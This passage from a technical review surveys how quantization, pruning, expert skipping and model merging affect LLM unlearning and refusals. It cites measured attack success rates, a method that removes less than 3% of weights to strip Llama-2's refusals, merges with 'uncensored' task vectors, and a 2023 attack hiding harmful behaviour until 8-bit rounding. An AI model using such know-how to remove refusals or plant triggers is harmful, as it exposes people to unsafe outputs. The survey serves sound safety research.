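| Gradient ascent alone | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 |
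| Gradient ascent + training on text to keep | 0.0 / 0.0 / 25.0 | 0.0 / 0.8 / 17.9 |
| Gradient ascent + penalty | 14.1 / 15.3 / 33.8 | 13.0 / 12.4 / 75.6 |
| NPO alone | 0.0 / 0.0 / 16.2 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 7.0 |
| NPO + training on text to keep | 0.3 / 0.1 / 33.2 | 0.4 / 0.9 / 66.0 |
| NPO + penalty | 16.6 / 17.0 / 34.1 | 12.4 / 11.7 / 70.9 |

The forgetting survived rounding to 8 bits, but rounding to 4 bits brought back much of the forgotten text for every method that tried to protect the model's other knowledge. Forgetting by gradient ascent alone survived 4-bit rounding, but the training had damaged the model so badly that it also scored zero on questions about the text it was supposed to remember.

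Across the methods with some protection, Zhang and colleagues report that the models kept an average of 21% of the unwanted knowledge at 16 bits and 83% at 4 bits. The first percentage is relative to the 16-bit model before unlearning, and the second is relative to a 4-bit copy of that model, which scores lower. For gradient ascent with a penalty, the Harry Potter score rose from 13.0 to 75.6. The paper gives this as a rise from 13% to 89%, because the model before unlearning scores 99.8 at 16 bits and 85.3 at 4 bits. Using the 4-bit baseline is a fair way to show that unlearning has stopped working, but it makes more knowledge seem to return. With the 16-bit baseline throughout, the 83% average drops to roughly 60%.

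A model that never trained on the forgotten news articles still scores 20.8 at continuing them, so the 25.0 for gradient ascent with extra training is weak evidence by itself that knowledge of the articles returned. Questions about the articles give clearer evidence. The same 4-bit copy scored 50.1 on these, compared with 36.0 for a 4-bit model that never trained on the articles and 54.4 for a 4-bit copy of the model before unlearning.

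Rounding also repaired damage that the unlearning had done. That copy's score on the news it was supposed to remember rose from 34.2 to 47.7 at 4 bits, almost the same as the 48.2 that the 4-bit model scored before unlearning. Another unlearning method, RMU, pushes the model's internal states on unwanted text towards a random direction. In the Harry Potter test, the model scored zero after RMU on questions about the text it was supposed to remember. At 4 bits it scored 41.8, and its match with the novels it was supposed to forget rose from 14.2 to 50.5. Random noise would be unlikely to restore lost abilities, so these results are good evidence that rounding was undoing the unlearning.

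GPTQ and AWQ gave no protection. For gradient ascent with extra training, the match with the news articles was 24.8 after GPTQ, 25.2 after AWQ and 25.0 after simple round-to-nearest.

Zhang and colleagues also tested facts about famous people. One method, which closely resembles refusal training, taught the model to reply "I do not know the answer" to questions about the chosen person. The score on these questions fell from 76.4 to 25.7, then rose to 47.3 after rounding to 4 bits. With NPO, the score rose much less, from 36.1 to 42.7.

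### Measuring the weight changes

*QUAIL* (Mishra and Mehreen, 2026) measured how far the weights of Llama-2-7B moved during unlearning, which used gradient ascent with extra training to make the model forget news articles. The average weight moved by about 0.00003, and 83% of the weights did not change. Saving a model in 16 bits also rounds its weights, which may explain why so many stayed identical.

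The paper then compares rounded versions of the models from before and after unlearning. At 8 bits 99.2% of the weights matched, and at 4 bits practically all of them did. Most real formats would show less overlap, because the paper bases its rounding step on the largest and smallest weights in the whole model. That makes the 4-bit step 0.27, while a format that rounds small groups of weights separately might have a step nearer 0.01. Even then, an average change of 0.00003 would alter only about 0.3% of the rounded weights. At 8 bits, with a step of 0.0006, it would alter about 5%.

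At least 95% of the weights should round to the same values at 8 bits as before the training, yet the forgetting of the articles persisted in 8-bit copies when Zhang and colleagues tested the same method. Matching weights therefore cannot fully explain why rounding undoes the training. At 8 bits, the weights that do cross a rounding boundary presumably preserve enough of the training because each jump is small. At 4 bits, the jumps are about seventeen times larger, and the result may be too noisy for the forgetting to persist.

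### Making the forgetting survive

If rounding undoes training because the changes to the weights are too small, larger changes should survive it. Zhang and colleagues tested this by raising the learning rate tenfold and updating only the parts of the model that mattered most to the unwanted text. For NPO with extra training, the 4-bit copy's match with the Harry Potter novels fell from 66.0 to zero. For gradient ascent with a penalty, it fell from 75.6 to 16.4. These results support the rounding explanation, but the larger changes also did more harm. In one model, they reduced the score on a test of truthfulness from 35.1 to 0.2, even before quantization.

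Mishra and Mehreen tried to force larger changes by adding a penalty when the model's outputs stayed too close to their earlier values. A model gives each possible next token a score. If zₖ is the score of token k before unlearning, z′ₖ is the score afterwards and K is the number of tokens, the penalty is

(1/K) Σ max(0, ½ − |z′ₖ − zₖ|).

The penalty disappears once every score has moved by at least half a point. But moving the outputs does not guarantee that any particular weight has crossed a rounding boundary, and the results are poor. Without the penalty, rounding to 4 bits raised the match with the forgotten articles from 0 to 24.4. With the penalty, the 4-bit score was between 24.2 and 37.0 in all ten settings. These scores do not support the claim in the paper's abstract that the method preserves forgetting at 4 bits.

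### DurableUn's conflicting results

*DurableUn* (Khan and Sohel, 2026) tested seven unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using questions about invented authors from the TOFU benchmark. Only four made the model forget, and simulated 4-bit rounding raised accuracy on the forgotten questions for all four.

| Method | Accuracy at 16 bits | Accuracy at simulated 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 2.8% | 26.2% |
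| SCRUB | 3.7% | 21.2% |
| GradDiff | 0.8% | 15.1% |
| SalUn | 1.1% | 5.1% |

The paper concludes that 8-bit rounding is harmless but 4-bit rounding is not. The 8-bit evidence is unconvincing because every method scored zero at 8 bits, even those that had never made the model forget. NPO scored 64% at 16 bits, 61% at 4 bits and 0% at 8 bits, but an 8-bit copy should not lose facts that a 4-bit copy keeps. The simulation used one scale for the whole model at 8 bits and a separate scale for each row of weights at 4 bits, so the 8-bit version was probably too coarse to work.

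The 4-bit result reversed under real quantization. The unlearning had trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a model already stored in 4 bits. Khan and Sohel merged the adapter into the model and quantized the result with standard software. At 4 bits, accuracy on the forgotten questions fell from 7.0% to 1.4% for gradient ascent and from 4.3% to 0.3% for GradDiff. At 8 bits, it rose from the same starting values to 11.0% and 7.1%. These increases are 57% and 65% in relative terms, but only 4.0 and 2.8 percentage points.

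The fall at 4 bits may have happened because the base model could not have known anything about invented authors. If the adapter held both the facts about them and the effect of training to forget those facts, rounding it away would remove both.

Results on other datasets are inconclusive. Accuracy on questions about real historical figures was 11% after gradient ascent, and simulated 4-bit rounding reduced it to 3%. The standard methods that Khan and Sohel tested had not made the model forget news articles, so there was little for rounding to restore.

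Khan and Sohel's method trains the model to forget under simulated rounding as well as at full precision. At 4 bits, accuracy on the questions it was trained to forget was 4.4%. But accuracy on the questions it was supposed to remember was only 4.5%, compared with 52% after ordinary gradient ascent.

### Two small replications

Two small independent replications also used TOFU. They tested rounding and magnitude pruning, which sets the smallest weights to zero, and measured the average probability that a model assigned to the correct answers. The table gives the share of the probability lost in unlearning that came back, so 100% is a full return. GradDiff combines gradient ascent with training on material the model should retain, and SimNPO is a variant of NPO.

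| Model | Unlearning method | Returned after 4-bit rounding | Returned after pruning 20% of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | GradDiff | 67% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RMU | 63% | 97% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SimNPO | 13% | 27% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | NPO | 22% | 42% |

Rounding the larger model to 8 bits brought back less than 2%. In the smaller model, no more than 3% returned after SimNPO or a method that taught the model to say "I don't know", as long as the rounded copy still worked. The 42% for NPO was the largest return in that replication. Even that copy did not produce the forgotten names and book titles when its tester asked it 20 of the questions, so a higher probability for the right answer does not always mean that a user can get the answer out of the model.

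Differences between the unlearning methods probably explain part of the gap between the replications. SimNPO, the only method used in both, resisted 4-bit rounding each time. In the larger model it had changed the weights two to four times as much as the other methods, which fits the rounding-step argument. The smaller model had also forgotten less under NPO before rounding. It gave the correct answers a probability of 0.209, compared with 0.116 for a model that had never learned them. Model size and training settings may matter too.

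Chance is another possible cause, because the smaller replication did not repeat its runs. When Khan and Sohel repeated SalUn three times with the same settings, accuracy at simulated 4 bits was 5%, 15% and 10%.

Pruning probably had a stronger effect than rounding because unlearning had concentrated its changes in the smallest weights. In one type of layer in the larger GradDiff model, 76% of the most-changed weights were among the smallest 10%. Setting these weights to zero erases the changes but does little harm, because the weights were already close to zero before unlearning. Pruning 30% of the weights brought back about 94% of the lost probability for all three methods in the larger model, including SimNPO. Larger weight changes preserved the forgetting much better under rounding than under pruning.

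### The return of censorship in R1 1776

The best-known case in a commercial service is R1 1776, a version of the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 released by Perplexity, an AI search company. DeepSeek-R1 refuses to discuss many topics that are politically sensitive in China, and Perplexity retrained it to answer questions about them.

According to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*, Perplexity collected 40,000 user prompts in several languages that had triggered censored responses. Perplexity's *R1 1776*, the official description of the retrained model, reports that people and AI judges looked for evasive or sanitised answers in a test of more than 1,000 examples. It also reports that the model did as well as DeepSeek-R1 on mathematics and reasoning.

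In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) found that the censorship came back in an 8-bit copy of the version with 70 billion parameters. They wrote the first words of the copy's reasoning so that it would go on to list forbidden topics. They then had it write six requests about each topic and try to answer them, and counted the topic as refused if it failed on at least half. The refused topics included Taiwan, human rights and the Chinese political system. When they gave 50 prompts from this search to the 16-bit version, its answers to politically sensitive questions were very different from the 8-bit copy's, in both English and Chinese.

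Perplexity's own online service showed similar censorship. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company had evaluated the unquantized model during development but was running the quantized one in production. The problem was fixed by 8 April 2025.

Rager and colleagues describe the contrast but don't give refusal rates for the two versions. Their 50 prompts also came from a search of the 8-bit copy, which probably exaggerates the difference. When prompts are chosen because one copy refuses them, almost any other copy will answer some of them through ordinary churn. But both the 8-bit copy and the production service refused across whole topics, so churn is unlikely to be the full explanation.

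### Can the rounding step explain an 8-bit effect?

The rounding-step argument fits this case less well than it fits unlearning. Unlearning makes very small changes to the weights, and these survived 8-bit rounding in Zhang and colleagues' tests and in the larger replication. Retraining a model to answer thousands of questions it used to refuse would normally change the weights at least as much.

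A coarse 8-bit format could still have undone the retraining. When a whole matrix shares one step size, a single unusually large weight makes the step larger for all the others. Mishra and Mehreen's 8-bit step, which was shared by an entire model, was 0.017, larger than the 4-bit step in the example at the start of this section. It is unclear whether Perplexity used a similar format.

An online discussion, *The "uncensored" Perplexity-R1-1776 becomes censored again after quantizing*, offers three explanations. One is that the retraining moved the weights by less than the rounding step, so rounding could return them to their old values. Another is that the model had learned a way of not refusing that small numerical errors could break. The latter fits an 8-bit effect more easily, because it does not require the weights to return to their old values. But the model would have to be unusually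 fragile, since 8-bit rounding left overall refusal rates almost unchanged in Kaya's chat models.

The third explanation is that DeepSeek trained R1 in an 8-bit format called FP8, so rounding to 8 bits may have moved the weights partly back to where they started. Any such return would be incomplete, because the copy that Rager and colleagues tested used int8, whose permitted values are evenly spaced, unlike those of FP8. Their 70-billion-parameter model was also a variant of Meta's Llama-3.3, not the 671-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained in FP8.

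The 8-bit copy refused to discuss the COVID-19 pandemic, although DeepSeek's own 70-billion-parameter model did answer on that topic. Under any of these explanations, this is evidence against the idea that rounding simply brought back the old model.

The discussion also mentions a 2023 paper describing an attack that hid a harmful behaviour in a model until its weights were rounded to 8 bits. Rounding to 8 bits can therefore change a model's behaviour sharply if its weights are close to the right rounding boundaries, although nobody is known to have arranged this in R1 1776. One commenter suggests measuring how far the retraining moved each weight. Comparing those distances with the 8-bit step would show whether rounding could have erased the retraining, or whether the fragile-mechanism explanation is more likely.

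## Does deleting parts of a model weaken its refusals?

Deleting parts of a model, known as pruning, can halve its refusals if enough is removed. Whether a short retraining restores them depends largely on the data used. Lighter pruning changes many individual answers but usually shifts the overall refusal rate by only a few percentage points. The choice of parts to delete matters as much as the amount, and some choices make a model refuse more.

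### Ways to prune a model

Magnitude pruning, which undid much of the unlearning in the two TOFU replications, deletes the smallest weights. But a small weight can still matter if it multiplies a large input, so a method called Wanda considers both. It runs sample text through the model and scores the weight Wᵢⱼ, which connects input j to output i, as

Sᵢⱼ = |Wᵢⱼ| × ‖Xⱼ‖₂,

where ‖Xⱼ‖₂ is the overall size of input j across the sample text. A weight of 0.02 on an input of size 10 scores 0.2, while a weight of 0.1 on an input of size 1 scores only 0.1. Magnitude pruning would delete the 0.02 weight, and Wanda would delete the 0.1 weight.

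Both methods leave zeros scattered through the model, which save time only if the software can skip them. Layer pruning instead removes whole layers of the model, usually the ones that change their input least. The shorter model runs faster on ordinary software.

Pruning often does enough damage that developers follow it with a short fine-tuning run, known as healing.

### Layer pruning and healing

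Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, removed between an eighth and a quarter of the blocks from four chat models of 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters. The models refused between 66% and 97% of 100 unsafe prompts before pruning, and between 29% and 51% afterwards.

These copies also kept at most 7% of their original scores in mathematics and 5% in calling software functions. The study counted refusals by searching for stock phrases and did not judge whether the other replies were harmful. Some of those replies may have been useless, so the fall in refusals probably overstates the rise in harmful help.

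The healing data consisted of six groups of prompts, each aimed at a different ability, with answers written by the original model. One group mixed harmful and harmless requests. The table shows how the mixture affected Qwen2.5-1.5B after healing on a million tokens. The balanced score averages the share of unsafe prompts refused and the share of harmless prompts answered. The two approximate figures follow from the balanced score and the over-refusal rate.

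| Version of Qwen2.5-1.5B | Unsafe prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Balanced score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97% | 51% | 0.73 |
| Healed on equal shares of all six groups | about 99% | 59% | 0.70 |
| Healed most on the worst-damaged abilities | about 68% | 9% | 0.80 |
| Healed without the safety group | 50% | 6% | 0.72 |

In the last row, the copy refused unsafe prompts 47 points less often than the original and answered harmless ones 45 points more often, so its balanced score barely moved. It had become less likely to refuse either kind of prompt, but a developer who checked only over-refusal would see a large improvement.

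Healing on equal shares restored the original's refusals along with its excessive caution, because the original had written the answers.

### What happens to the refusal direction

Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used Wanda to delete half the weights of two chat models, then measured the refusal direction again. As sample text, they gave Wanda either ordinary instructions or harmful requests with refusals. The table compares each pruned copy's refusal direction with the original's and gives the ASR on 100 harmful requests, both plain and with an added string designed to make models comply.

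| Model | Copy | Similarity of direction | ASR, plain | ASR, with added string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Original | 1 | 16% | 9% |
| | Wanda, refusals | 0.35 | 17% | 13% |
| | Wanda, ordinary text | 0.54 | 17% | 24% |
| | Magnitude | 0.34 | 60% | 35% |
| Llama-3-8B | Original | 1 | 1% | 1% |
| | Wanda, refusals | 0.73 | 1% | 4% |
| | Wanda, ordinary text | 0.90 | 4% | 13% |

Refusal still depended on a single direction in every copy. Erasing the new direction made the copy comply with harmful requests, and adding it made the copy refuse harmless ones. Chhabra and Khalili conclude that the shift in this direction explains the loss of safety.

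The table only weakly supports this. In both models, the Wanda copy whose direction had shifted further was harder to attack. The similarity scores may also exaggerate the shift. The method picks the direction from whichever layer and token position works best, and in all four copies that scored below 0.8, it had picked a different layer or token position than in the original.

Their repair adds some of the original direction r back into one layer of the pruned copy. Each weight matrix W that writes to the model's internal state becomes W + α r rᵀW, with α set to 0.01 or 0.02, which amplifies the component of the layer's output along r. The repair reduced the ASR on plain requests by a relative 17% to 41% and changed accuracy on five general tests by at most 2 points. For the magnitude-pruned Llama-2, the reduction was 20%, which would leave an ASR of about 48%, three times the original model's.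 The repair also fills in that layer's deleted weights, which undoes a little of the saving from pruning.

### Smaller cuts

Pruning can weaken refusals well before half the weights are gone. In *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs*, Patel, Gervacio and colleagues (2025) used a method that chooses which parts of the model to skip for each batch of prompts. They measured how often the pruned model failed to refuse, treating the original model's behaviour as perfect. When the pruning ratio rose from 0.15 to 0.3, the failure rate rose from 29.0% to 31.3% for Llama-2-7B-Chat and from 5.8% to 16.9% for Qwen2.5-14B.

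Patel and colleagues' safer variant checks whether a prompt activates the model as harmful prompts do and, if so, keeps the parts that harmful prompts activate most. At a pruning ratio of 0.3, this cut the failure rate to 25.4% for Llama and 9.2% for Qwen. They also found that replies became less toxic at high pruning ratios, but they warn that this may only mean the text had become flatter and less coherent.

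Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization*, tested six models small enough for phones and workstations. They made four copies of each, two by quantization and two by magnitude pruning of 10% or 20% of the weights. Their main measure, "safety erosion", counts prompts that the original refused and the copy did not. It omits prompts that only the copy refused, but subtracting safety erosion from the total number of changed answers gives their number. Each cell below gives refusals lost, then refusals gained, out of 100 harmful prompts.

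| Model | 8-bit | 4-bit | 10% pruned | 20% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2 / 10 | 5 / 16 | 9 / 11 | 14 / 10 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1 / 1 | 4 / 1 | 0 / 3 | 2 / 4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 8 / 4 | 10 / 12 | 9 / 9 | 10 / 12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 / 3 | 4 / 4 | 2 / 2 | 7 / 2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 / 4 | 2 / 4 | 1 / 3 | 4 / 7 |
| Mistral-7B | 6 / 2 | 9 / 9 | 7 / 7 | 7 / 5 |

Most of these changes cancel out, as they did in Kaya's quantized copies, though the paper describes the results as severe degradation. At 20% pruning, three models refused less than before and three refused more. The largest net loss was 5 prompts in 100, for Qwen2.5-7B, which is too few to distinguish from chance. The scoring was also crude, because it counted any reply containing a word such as "dangerous" or "illegal" as a refusal, even if the reply went on to answer the request. The test also cut replies off at 64 tokens.

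### Running fewer experts

A mixture-of-experts model contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. Running fewer experts than usual saves time without deleting anything from the model. *SafeStart* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues, 2026) tested nine such models and reports its main results with about two-thirds of the usual experts running. Under a jailbreak that forbids apologies and disclaimers, the attack success rate rose from 46.6% to 65.0% in Qwen1.5-MoE. It rose by 9.5 points in OLMoE and 6.6 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, but fell by 5.3 in Moonlight and 4.2 in Qwen3.

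Ordinary checks would not have revealed the problem. The three affected models lost less than two points on a test of general knowledge, and the rate at which Qwen1.5-MoE refused harmless requests fell from 24.0% to 18.8%. Without the jailbreak, the attack success rate against Qwen1.5-MoE did not change overall.

The damage happened very early in the reply, as work on shallow alignment would predict. Of the 101 Qwen1.5-MoE replies that turned harmful, 92 differed from the original model's reply at the first token. Running every expert for the prompt and the first eight tokens of the reply, then fewer for the rest, brought the attack success rate of all three affected models to within 1.3 points of the original models' rates.

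Skipping experts also moved the model's internal state along the refusal direction, towards the harmless side, just before the reply began. Even skipping them only while the model computed the first token raised the attack success rate (ASR), and moving the state back removed 97% of that rise in Qwen1.5-MoE and 71% in OLMoE. This is better evidence that the refusal direction plays a role than a change in the direction itself, because moving the state back also lowered the ASR.

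Permanently deleting experts might have different effects. *It Takes a MAESTRO To Prune Bad Experts* (2026) reports that scores for truthfulness, gender bias and moral judgement remained stable after such pruning, but these tests do not measure refusal.

### Pruning that makes a model safer

In *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, Si, Li and colleagues (2026) used pruning to remove unsafe behaviour. They collected safe and unsafe replies from a model and computed a Wanda score for each weight on each set. They then deleted weights whose score was much higher on the unsafe replies, a few at a time, until about 3% were gone. The share of unsafe replies from Mistral-7B fell from 22.8% to 1.17%.

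But the model also refused more harmless requests, with over-refusal rising from 22.7% to 46.0%, and its score for general usefulness fell from 8.07 to 7.13 out of 10. The tradeoff was better in the 12-billion-parameter Mistral-Nemo, where unsafe replies fell from 24.2% to 4.3% while over-refusal rose from 17.7% to 25.3%. Deleting 3% evenly across Mistral-7B in one pass worked badly, leaving 11.2% of replies unsafe and cutting usefulness to 2.70.

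Pruning may make a model safer even when it doesn't target unsafe behaviour. Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024), in *Pruning for Protection*, found that moderate Wanda pruning made chat models more resistant to jailbreaks, though the benefit depended on how safe the model was before pruning. The effect also depended on the starting model in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), where pruning the weights behind harmful answers increased refusals in models with safety training and reduced them in models without it.

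### A small set of safety weights

Pruning, which deletes some of a model's weights, can strengthen or weaken refusals because refusal seems to depend on a small share of the weights. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for these weights in Llama-2 chat models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. They scored each weight by |W × ∂L/∂W|, where L measures how badly the model predicts a given set of replies. The score estimates how much L would change if the weight were set to zero. They computed the score once for refusals of harmful requests and once for ordinary answers, then deleted the weights that ranked high for refusals but not for ordinary answers.

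Wei and colleagues deleted less than 3% of the weights, choosing those that mattered for refusals but sparing those that ordinary answers also needed. This raised the attack success rate from 0 to over 90%. In the smaller model, average accuracy on six general tests stayed above 50%, compared with 58% before. When they deleted the top-ranked refusal weights without sparing the ones needed for ordinary answers, accuracy fell to about 35%.

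Deleting the weights that mattered least to refusals made the 7-billion-parameter model slightly harder to attack through altered sampling settings. Deleting weights at random made it less safe, and removing just 10% of the weights this way pushed its accuracy below 50%.

A pruning method should therefore weaken refusals if it deletes the safety weights, and may strengthen them if it deletes weights that compete with refusal. The outcome can depend on the sample text, because a weight that matters only for refusing may look dispensable if the text contains no refusals. Chhabra and Khalili's results fit this explanation. Under attack with the added string, their Llama-2 copy had an ASR of 13% when Wanda's sample text contained refusals and 24% when it did not, with the same number of weights deleted.

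This is still only a partial explanation, because Wei and colleagues tested only Llama-2, and the studies of ordinary pruning did not check whether removing these particular weights caused the loss of refusals. How concentrated refusal is in a few weights may also depend on training. In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) deleted safety-critical neurons during fine-tuning so that other parts of the model had to learn to refuse, and the resulting models resisted pruning attacks much better.

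### Is pruning worse than quantization?

Pruning is generally considered worse for safety than quantization. *LLMCBench* (2024), a comparison of compression methods, gives quantized models trustworthiness scores above 95 and pruned models scores below 95, but its measure is much broader than refusal. Chhabra and Khalili compared the two methods on the same models and found that quantization left the refusal direction almost unchanged. They say this is why quantized models are safer, but they give no attack success rates for the quantized copies. Keeping the refusal direction also doesn't guarantee that a model will keep refusing, since Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ copies kept theirs and still lost many refusals.

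Li and colleagues compare behaviour on the same models and prompts. On average across the six models, 20% pruning changed 14.0% of answers, 4-bit rounding changed 13.3% and 8-bit rounding 7.2%, but the average net change in refusals was at most 2 points for each method. In Qwen1.5-MoE, running fewer experts raised the attack success rate by 18.4 points, while a 4-bit GPTQ copy lowered it by 8.5 points despite losing more accuracy.

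These comparisons favour pruning because the pruned and quantized copies differ in size. Deleting 20% of the weights saves at most 20% of the memory, while rounding from 16 bits to 4 saves about 70%. Even deleting half the weights saves no more memory than rounding to 8 bits, which barely changed the overall rate of harmful answers in Kaya's tests. Pruning therefore probably weakens refusals more for each gigabyte saved, but none of these studies measures attack success in pruned and quantized copies of equal size.

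## Does merging models dilute safety training?

Merging can raise a model's attack success rate from about 20% to 58%, but in other cases the rate stays close to zero. The result depends mostly on which models are merged, how much weight each one gets, and how reliably the base model refused before the merge.

Merging is popular because it requires no training or data. Someone who wants a chat model to be better at maths can use simple arithmetic to combine its weights with those of a model specialised in maths. *When Skills Meet Safety* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that public model hubs host tens of thousands of merged models.

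### How merging works

A task vector is the weights of a fine-tuned model minus the weights of the model it started from. If θ_base stands for the weights of the base model, τᵢ for the task vector of specialist i and λᵢ for its coefficient, then

θ_merged = θ_base + Σ λᵢτᵢ.

Task arithmetic uses this formula unchanged. Averaging takes the mean of the models' weights, which gives each of N models a coefficient of 1/N. TIES drops the smallest changes in each task vector. Where some vectors raise a weight and others lower it, TIES keeps only the changes in the direction with the larger total. DARE deletes a random share of the changes and scales up the rest to compensate.

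The models must have started from the same weights. Two networks trained separately can do the same job with their internal units in a different order, so averaging them would blend unrelated units, as Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, explain. Fine-tuning from a shared base keeps the units in place and the weights close together. For two trained models with weights θ₁ and θ₂, the loss (the error that training reduces) of their average exceeds the mean of their two losses by at most

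(L/8) × ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²,

where L measures how sharply the loss can curve. Halving the distance between the models cuts this limit to a quarter.

The limit is little reassurance about safety, though. The loss usually averages prediction errors over many tokens, while refusal depends heavily on the first few tokens of a reply. A merged model could therefore stop refusing many requests with barely any change in its average loss.

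### A model with two weights

Suppose a model has two weights, which are 0.50 and 0.20 after pretraining. Safety training raises the first by 0.04, to 0.54. The safety-tuned model is the base for the merge.

Suppose safety training raised a model's first weight from 0.5 to 0.54 and left its second at 0.2. Merging in a specialist with task vector (−0.03, +0.05) at a coefficient of 0.8 adds −0.024 to the first weight and +0.04 to the second. The merged weights are 0.516 and 0.24, so only 40% of the safety change is left. A coefficient of 0.4 would have left 70%. If the task vector is (0, +0.05) instead, the first weight stays at 0.54 and all of the safety change remains at any coefficient.

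Averaging can weaken the safety change even if no task vector opposes it. Suppose another developer trains a specialist directly from the pretrained model and ends with weights of 0.50 and 0.25. Averaging these with the safety-tuned model's weights gives 0.52 and 0.225, which halves both the safety change and the change that added the new skill. This merge dilutes the safety change, whereas the first merge cancelled part of it.

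In a real model, half of the weight change need not produce half of the refusals.

### Harmful and harmless ingredients

Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues found in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* (2024) that a merge can pass on a misaligned model's unsafe behaviour along with its skills, even when the other models are safe. To prevent this, they generated safety examples and adjusted each merge to do well on them. They measured safety by giving models fixed prompts and having a classifier judge the replies.

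Ma and colleagues built a more systematic test, SkillSafe-Bench, with 120 merged models covering every combination of three base models, two added skills, four merging methods and five coefficients. One skill was harmless mathematics, and the other came from an "uncensored" copy of each base model, whose maker had erased the refusal direction. Each merged model answered 400 harmful requests, and an answer counted as harmful only if two judge models agreed that it was. The table gives the ASR for task arithmetic.

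| Base model | Added skill | Base alone | λ = 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Maths | 19.5% | 17.5% | 11.7% | 10.0% | 9.8% | 10.7% |
| | Uncensored | 19.5% | 26.8% | 32.5% | 46.0% | 58.0% | 60.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Maths | 17.0% | 7.5% | 7.0% | 7.7% | 6.0% | 7.5% |
| | Uncensored | 17.0% | 18.2% | 24.7% | 30.7% | 38.0% | 53.0% |
| Mistral-7B | Maths | 48.3% | 51.5% | 62.0% | 65.0% | 65.5% | 65.2% |
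| | Uncensored | 48.3% | 50.7% | 57.8% | 59.0% | 62.7% | 65.2% |

Adding the uncensored skill made every base model less safe, and larger coefficients reduced safety more. At a coefficient of 1.0, task arithmetic reproduces the uncensored model, because adding the whole task vector to the base model produces that model. At intermediate coefficients, the attack success rate (ASR) did not rise in proportion to the coefficient. At 0.6, Qwen's ASR had risen 65% of the way to the uncensored model's, but Llama's had risen only 38%.

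Most of the apparent safety gain of the maths merges of Qwen and Llama over their bases is a scoring error. The gain came mainly from requests to reproduce copyrighted text, where a check for word-for-word copying did not support the judges' verdicts.

Mistral started with much weaker refusals, and merging in the mathematics skill did at least as much damage as merging in the uncensored one. Ma and colleagues conclude that almost any merge can erode a weakly aligned base, while a strongly aligned one tolerates harmless skills. Only one weakly aligned model supports the first claim, and the second has exceptions. Adding a general instruction-following skill to Qwen2.5-7B at a coefficient of 0.6 raised its attack success rate from about 20% to 28%. In a follow-up test on the larger Qwen2.5-14B, the maths merge raised the rate from 8% to 14%.

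The choice among the four merging methods changed the attack success rate by at most 3.5 percentage points. But each merge added only one task vector to its base model, so TIES had no sign conflicts between vectors to resolve, and a weighted average of the base and specialist models is the same calculation as task arithmetic. The choice could matter more when merging several task vectors that conflict.

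In *A Single Suffix to Break Them All*, Zhe, Tan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six chat models on five harmless datasets of general instructions, code and mathematics, then combined the resulting vectors two at a time for each model. On plain harmful requests, the merged Llama-2 models of 7 and 13 billion parameters had an average attack success rate of zero across the ten pairings. For each of the other four base models, the average was at most 4%.

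Every fine-tuned model had an attack success rate near zero before merging, after one gentle pass through its training data, so the merges had little unsafe behaviour to inherit. The test was also easy. The unmerged chat models refused almost all of its requests, so it could miss a modest loss of safety.

### Spotting a dangerous ingredient

In the two-weight example, a task vector that leaves the first weight alone cannot hurt safety. Ma and colleagues tried to use the same idea to screen real task vectors before merging. They compared each base model with a copy with its refusal direction erased, found the main directions in which the weights differed, and measured how much of each task vector lay along them. The overlap was 0.99 for the uncensored vectors, partly because the reference directions came from the same kind of edit. It was about 0.001 for the mathematics, code, medicine, finance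 and law vectors.

Subtracting the overlapping part before merging reduced the damage from that edit. For Qwen2.5-7B with the uncensored skill at a coefficient of 0.6, the attack success rate fell from 46% to 18%, while accuracy on maths problems stayed at 80%.

The screen failed on models that had lost their refusals in other ways. One public model, uncensored by further training, had an ASR of 63% alone but an overlap of only 0.001, the same as a harmless skill. Merging it into Qwen at 0.6 raised the ASR to 47%, and subtracting the overlap lowered it only to 45%. The two-weight picture is therefore too simple, because a task vector can weaken refusals without overlapping the weight directions that carry one known way of losing them.

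A model's label is no better a guide to whether merging it will weaken safety training. One model published as "abliterated", meaning its refusal direction had supposedly been removed, had an attack success rate (ASR) of 21%, barely above the original Qwen's, and merging it did no damage. Its next version had an ASR of 68% and raised the merged model's to 62%. Testing each version before merging would have distinguished the two.

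### Fixed prompts and adaptive tests

All of these results come from testing every model with the same fixed prompts. In an adaptive test, the tester keeps changing the prompt in response to each model, as a determined attacker would. Ma and colleagues ran both kinds of test on the same 50 harmful requests. The merges in this table use a coefficient of 0.6.

| Model | ASR, fixed prompts | ASR, adaptive test |
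|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24% | 48% |
| with maths | 10% | 28% |
| with uncensored skill | 52% | 54% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20% | 22% |
| with maths | 6% | 12% |
| with uncensored skill | 30% | 34% |
| Mistral-7B | 50% | 50% |
| with maths | 64% | 54% |
| with uncensored skill | 58% | 68% |

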